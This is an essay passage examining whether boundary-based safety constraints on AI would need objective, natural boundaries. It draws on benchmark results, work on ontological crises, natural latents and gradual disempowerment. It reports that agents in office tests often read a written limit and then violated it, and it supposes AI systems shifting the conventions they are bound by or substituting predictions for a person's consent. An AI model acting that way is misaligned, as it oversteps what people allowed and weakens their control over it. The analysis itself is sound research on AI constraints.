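DeepSeek V4 Pro acted safely on 83.6% of the unauthorised tasks in *AgentBoundary*. If it had been that safe in every attempt at BARC-Bench, it would have got through all five attempts safely on at least about 41% of the tasks (0.836⁵), but it did so on 9.1%. The selection of difficult tasks for BARC-Bench probably explains part of the gap. The tests also present different dangers. The unauthorised requests in *AgentBoundary* serve a harmful purpose, whereas users in BARC-Bench want something legitimate and the harm lies in how the agent does it. An agent that has learned to watch for bad requests may therefore miss the harm in BARC-Bench.

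### Following a boundary without a theory of it

None of this software depends on an answer to van Inwagen's question. A nihilist and a universalist could draw the same outlines when annotating pictures of cats for SAM 3, and an agent can keep an employee's improvement plan off a public calendar whether or not employees are composite objects. A constraint that relied on systems like these could therefore be verdict-neutral, as long as it did not require counting everything that exists.

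The boundaries that these systems follow still depend on people's choices. SAM 3 follows the judgements of Meta's annotators, and a successful agent in BARC-Bench follows its employer's records and the reviewers' idea of tact. The searches of raw data depend least on people, but people chose the variables, the tolerance and the preference for simple descriptions. These searches also produced the boundaries that would be least useful for a safety rule, such as a single agent made of separate solar panels. Researchers may find better criteria, but they would need a way to recognise them. Beck and Ramstead wanted the results largely to match human intuition, and anyone who judges a search that way is relying on convention again.

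It is less clear how well learned boundaries hold up in unfamiliar conditions. Carion and colleagues tested SAM 3 on 13 varied collections of images without further training, and it scored 61.0 out of 100 for locating objects. On a set of collections from specialised fields, with labels unlike those it had learned, it scored 15.2. Ten examples of each kind of object raised this to 36.5. In another experiment, they removed all food and drink from the training data and then added it back in different forms. Labels that software had produced and checked were eventually about as useful as labels that people had checked. An AI might therefore extend a human convention to a new area without much human help, but in this case people already had settled views about where one item of food ends and another begins.

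None of these experiments shows what an agent would do after an ontology shift, when its basic categories have changed. Yang and colleagues trained and tested their smaller model on different tasks, but built both sets on the same principle. The workplaces in BARC-Bench are fictional but familiar, and most tasks contain a single hazard.

In all of these tests, researchers could mark an answer as wrong by comparing it with a reference, such as an annotator's outline or a list of forbidden actions. They would have no such reference for a patient whose mind a machine had just copied. One AI system might consistently draw a boundary around her body, and another around both her body and the copy. Measuring their reliability would not show which was right, because someone would first have to decide what the systems were supposed to track.

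## How boundaries without objective backing could fail

If people decide what an AI should protect, and nothing in nature settles whether they decided well, their decision can fail because they change their minds or disagree, or because the AI comes to describe the world in new terms or predicts people too well. Some other harms would get past a boundary-based constraint even if every boundary had an exact basis in nature.

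### Changing the convention

Suppose a restaurant chain tells its AI waiters to leave alone whatever people customarily treat as part of a person, which under the Texas ruling includes a plate in the hand. At first the waiters ask before taking a plate, and guests agree because it speeds up the meal. After some years the question seems pointless, and people no longer think of a plate in someone's hand as part of them. The waiters may now take plates without asking, because their own behaviour has changed what the rule forbids, even though they never broke it.

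This could also happen on purpose. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that AI could replace people as artists and even as companions, and could give states unprecedented influence over culture and behaviour. They also expect companies that profit from replacing workers to spend some of that money on shaping policy and public opinion. A rule that follows public opinion would change as opinion changed, though the paper does not discuss boundary-based constraints. A boundary based on tracking would also change if developers retrained the system on people's new judgements.

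Critch gives a partial reply in a passage quoted in *«Boundaries/Membranes» and AI safety compilation*, where he writes that an AI must not interfere too much with a person's thinking about whether to correct it. He treats the ability to make that decision as having its own boundary. A designer could extend this to people's thinking about what the AI should protect. But interference is hard to separate from ordinary influence, since davidad could not settle even whether advertising crosses a boundary. If what counts as interference is also a matter of convention, an AI could change that convention first.

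A designer could instead freeze the convention as it stood on a certain date, but doing this in Texas in 1950 would have preserved racial segregation. It seems better to let the rule change only when a legislature or another human institution approves, although an AI could influence its members too. So far, this kind of failure has been predicted but not observed.

### Rival conventions

People already live with rival conventions, such as those for when someone counts as dead. Doctors in California declared Jahi McMath dead, but New Jersey law allowed her treatment to continue. AI systems could inherit such disagreements and act on them faster than people do.

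One AI might run a brain-dead patient's ventilator under a convention on which she is alive, while another arranges transplants under a convention on which she is dead and has donated her heart. Both detect the same heartbeat and lack of brain activity, so better sensors would not settle the disagreement. If the first AI must also stop others from crossing boundaries, it has to prevent the operation, which the second would regard as interference with a lawful donation.

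The philosopher Joe Carlsmith discusses the ethics of boundaries in his essay series *Otherness and control in the age of AGI*. He asks when something becomes property and whether wild animals have rights to their territory. He also expects new disputes when people can create suffering in digital minds on their own computers, since owning the computer would not make that acceptable. He does not claim that the structure of this ethic is natural enough for many different agents to arrive at it.

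Critch is more hopeful. In *Acausal normalcy* (2023), which the compilation also excerpts, he guesses that respect for boundaries is probably a fairly normal value even among agents who can reason about one another but never communicate. Both views could be right, because agents can agree that boundaries matter but disagree about where they are, as the two hospital AIs do.

This problem affects convention most, but it also affects tracking if developers train systems on the judgements of different groups. People usually handle it by agreeing on who decides. A patient can record her own definition of death, and a court can determine which state's law applies. The commenter on *What does davidad want from «boundaries»?* even considers it an advantage that designers can use boundaries where more than one definition would work. A shared procedure would be enough for the hospital, as long as both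 AIs accepted it. It would help less if two countries claimed the same valley, because they would also disagree about whose courts have authority there.

### When an AI's categories change

A developer may define a protected thing in terms that the AI later stops using. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011), an early analysis of this problem, describes an agent that has learned classical physics and aims to keep a region at a certain temperature, which its designers specified by the movement of atoms. The agent then adopts quantum physics. In its new model, atoms are no longer basic or clearly defined and may not appear at all, so the agent can't tell how well a given state meets its goal.

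De Blanc translates each state of the new model into probabilities over states of the old one. The agent values a new state by averaging the values of the old states, weighted by these probabilities. To find the translation, a program also builds one in the opposite direction. It adjusts both so that translating a state into the other model, predicting what an action will do there and translating the result back gives nearly the same prediction as you would get without switching models.

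He tried this on an agent whose model of a corridor has four squares. The agent can detect only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither, and its goal is to stand at the right end. It then learns that the corridor has five squares. In the best of ten runs, the program matched the ends of the old model with the ends of the new one, so the agent's goal was still to stand at the right end, as most people would expect.

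The squares matched less exactly in the middle of the corridor, where the new third square from the left corresponded about half to the old second square and half to the old third. If the agent's goal had been to stand on the old third square, the same translation would have given full value to the new fourth square and about half value to the new third. If something in a new model corresponded about half to a patient, the designer would still have to decide whether to protect it.

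De Blanc calls his method ad hoc and says it would take too much computation for large models. The method also assumes that the agent keeps the same sensors and possible actions.

Later work looks for concepts that are certain to survive. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, consider two observers, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about two parts of the world but explain them with different concepts. Bob may use any concepts that fully account for the connection between the two parts. Alice can be sure that her concept is recoverable from his if and only if it meets two conditions:

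- Once you know the concept's value, the two parts tell you nothing more about each other.
- You can work out the concept's value from either part alone.

The second condition is needed because Bob might use one of the two parts as his explanation, and Alice's concept would then have to be recoverable from that part.

Temperature roughly meets both conditions. You can estimate it from any sizeable chunk of a gas at equilibrium, and once you know it, you can learn almost nothing more about one chunk from the details of a distant one. So de Blanc's agent might be able to keep its goal even if its new physics has no atoms, provided that physics makes the same predictions about the chunks. The guarantee also weakens gradually when the conditions hold only approximately. If you flip a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times and then another 1,000 times, the same side usually comes up more often in both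 rounds. Wentworth and Lorell's theorem implies that someone who knew the coin's exact bias would have at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about which side came up more often in the first round.

They also describe systems in which some features last while everything else is scrambled, and they expect the lasting features to be concepts of this kind. A patient's genome might qualify over a decade. But conjoined twins share a genome, and a corpse keeps one for a while, so a concept could translate perfectly and still fail to identify what the constraint was meant to protect. The interval also matters, because if a bruise lasts from Monday to Tuesday, a concept that explained everything the patient's body has in common on those two days would have to include the bruise.

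Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that such concepts do not always exist. They also assume agreement about predictions, at least for the two parts in question, but people often adopt a new theory because its predictions differ. However, they note that today's neural networks seem to contain many concepts that humans can interpret, and that different networks develop similar ones. They take this as evidence that concepts usually converge to a large extent.

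Our own moral categories may be no safer. Carlsmith doubts that our concepts of sentience and consciousness will survive scrutiny well enough to carry the moral weight people put on them. He worries that they may turn out like phlogiston, the substance chemists once thought burning things released. A constraint that protected conscious beings would then need a new category, whether it was based on metaphysics, convention or tracking. Scientists have replaced many categories this way, but the loss of a protected category in an AI is still only a prediction.

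### A better predictor

A boundary could also disappear because an AI predicts someone too well, as with the brain scan in *What does davidad want from «boundaries»?*, a 2024 dialogue between davidad and Chris Lakin. Davidad suggested that an AI could use boundaries to pick out the humans and then treat them as players in a cooperative game. Lakin replied that others are sovereign from your perspective only to the extent that you lack information about their internal state.

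If a person's boundary is defined by what an observer cannot predict about her internal state, it shrinks as the observer's predictions improve and could disappear. Suppose a patient is choosing between two treatments and her doctor has no idea which she will pick. Her choice contains one bit of information for the doctor, about 0.08 bits for an AI that predicts it correctly 99% of the time, and none for an AI with a perfect simulation of her.

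Critch's measures fail differently, since every division of the world passes for an observer who knows everything, and nothing singles out the patient's.

The practical danger is that an AI may see no point in asking a patient's permission for an operation if it is certain she would agree. Its prediction would then replace her decision. Most people would want the AI to ask even if it could predict their answer.

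Davidad's suggestion, which he said he had not thought much about, avoids this if a rule makes the AI treat the patient as a player, however well it can predict her. A second reply is to define the boundary by causes instead of ignorance. The test in *Discovering Agents* is whether a mouse would choose differently if the cheese were usually elsewhere, and the answer is the same for an experimenter who can predict its every move. The law of battery does not depend on prediction either, since a punch is just as unlawful if the attacker foresaw exactly how the victim would react.

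The failure therefore affects only versions of the three groundings that rely on statistical independence: software that tracks boundaries by looking for it, and a metaphysics that identifies real boundaries with it. The failure is a prediction, because nobody can yet scan and simulate a human brain in the necessary detail.

### Many small crossings

The remaining two failures do not depend on whether boundaries are objective. A limit on average or maximum infiltration can miss leakage spread over many steps. A limit on a discounted average, another option in *«Boundaries», Part 3a*, gives later steps less weight and can also miss this leakage.

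Suppose a constraint limits average infiltration to 0.05 bits a step, and an AI causes 0.04 bits at every step. The average, discounted average and maximum are all 0.04, so the AI stays within the limit by any of these measures. But over 1,000 steps the infiltration totals 40 bits, enough to select one possibility out of about a trillion (2⁴⁰).

For example, the AI might be adjusting a patient's implanted drug pump. No single adjustment makes a noticeable difference, but a thousand in the same direction could leave her permanently drowsy. This could happen even if the measurements were accurate and the boundary matched a natural one, so the designer's choice among the three groundings makes no difference.

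Limiting the total is an imperfect remedy because harmless influences add up too. Background leakage of only 0.001 bits a step also reaches 40 bits after 40,000 steps. The total doesn't measure harm either, because a thousand adjustments could add up to the same 40 bits but cancel each other out, leaving the patient as she was. A better rule might limit both what may enter her body in any one period and how far her condition drifts from what it would have been without the AI. The designer would then have to specify which differences in her condition matter, which cannot be determined by counting bits.

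A limit on each AI's total would also fail if 1,000 AI systems each contributed 0.04 bits once. *Why do we need social singularity* (Jedlička, 2026) summarises a similar scenario by the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh, in which comparatively mild harms from manipulation, surveillance and economic disruption accumulate until society collapses. That scenario is a prediction, and the figures for the pump are invented, but the pattern is familiar from air pollution, where many cars together cause illness that no single car would.

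### Harm without a crossing

*Gradual Disempowerment*, co-written by Nora Ammann of the Safeguarded AI programme, describes how an economy could stop serving people without anyone attacking them. You can buy a coffee because farmers, drivers and baristas want your money, and you probably have money because you do useful work. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of the American economy, and labour's share has stayed close to 60% for over a century. If AI systems did nearly all work better and more cheaply, most people would lose their main income unless governments redistributed wealth on an unprecedented scale.

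Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In the milder one, people stay fairly rich but lose their influence over what the economy produces. In the worse one, AI systems outcompete them for land, energy and raw materials, and people struggle to meet basic needs while total output grows. Nobody has to break into a house or touch anyone for this to happen, so a rule against boundary crossings would not be triggered. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classifies this kind of loss of control as unintentional, and notes that it involves many AI systems and has no single defining event.

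Carlsmith uses a gentler case to distinguish losing power from being attacked. People who love paperclips become richer and more influential than everyone else, entirely through honest trade. They obey every law and leave other people safe on ample land, but they turn most of the universe's resources into paperclips. Carlsmith would consider this a catastrophic waste, though a very different wrong from killing people and taking what they own. He adds that a world could lose all love, joy and even consciousness through processes that violated no laws or property rights.

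One response is to widen the boundary. *a necessary membrane formalism feature* argues that closing every gap humans can find would not protect a man called Steve from a clever AI that wanted to hurt him. His boundary would have to cover the AI forming any preferences about him. This turns a rule about what an AI may do to Steve into a rule about what it may want. It would not help him in the failing economy, which can happen without any AI having preferences about him.

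Jedlička gives the best reply to the economic prediction, objecting that Kulveit and colleagues include only feedback that makes things worse. Historically, people have interpreted new technologies, argued about them and organised against them, and he finds it implausible that a society would slide into catastrophe without meaningful opposition. Kulveit and colleagues had already argued that AI would weaken such opposition, because workers whom employers no longer need would gain little by striking, and companies would use their wealth to influence governments. Jedlička seems right that public resistance makes the outcome less certain. But a boundary-based constraint would contribute nothing to that resistance, and he expects it could bring major social conflict, perhaps before the most advanced AI arrives.

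Davidad's additional goals, such as clean water and food, would help more than any refinement of the boundary, because they would require the AI to keep providing for people. Labour's steady share of income suggests that the economic failure had not begun when Kulveit and colleagues wrote their paper.

### Whether objective backing would help

The table shows which groundings each failure affects.

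| Failure | Metaphysics | Convention | Tracking | Observed or predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI changes the convention | Not directly | Yes | If developers retrain on new opinions | Predicted |
| Rival conventions | Not if one answer is true | Yes | If systems learn from different groups | Observed among people, predicted between AI systems |
| Ontology shift | If the old category was mistaken | Yes | Yes | Observed in science, predicted for protected categories in AI |
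| Better predictor | If real boundaries are statistical | No | If the software looks for statistical independence | Predicted |
| Many small crossings | Yes | Yes | Yes | Observed in pollution, predicted for AI constraints |
| Harm without a crossing | Yes | Yes | Yes | Predicted |

Suppose scientists discovered an exact natural boundary around each patient. The waiters could not move it by changing people's habits, and the dispute over the ventilator might have a correct answer. A brain scan would not remove the boundary, because the boundary would not depend on what anyone knew. An AI with better theories might be more likely to recognise it, much as Wentworth and Lorell expect systems with limited capacity to settle on the simplest concept that explains a connection. If two systems disagreed about the boundary, developers could test them and find out which was wrong.

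Even if a boundary is objective, an AI would still have to detect it. One program merged solar panels into a single agent, although almost anyone would count them as separate objects. People can also be wrong about objective facts, so an AI persuasive enough to change a convention might convince doctors that the natural boundary is somewhere else.

The AI would also need a reason to respect the boundary. Carlsmith observes that, in the picture of AI risk he is discussing, only "hard power, and ethics" make a boundary bind, and being part of nature is neither. In the office tests, agents often read a written limit and then violated it, so knowing where the limit was did not stop them. The truth about composition might even make a constraint worse. If each of us really is a thousand overlapping persons, a minimising rule would count all of them.

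These objections show that objective backing would not be enough by itself, but they do not show that it would be useless. Conventional boundaries also need an AI that detects and respects them. A natural boundary would add stability and, in some disputes, an answer. Designers can get much of that stability by writing down a definition and letting only people change it, and courts correct one another without discovering natural boundaries. But with only conventional boundaries, a family that rejected a hospital's definition of death would have no evidence that they were mistaken, and somebody would still have to decide which of the two AIs should give way.
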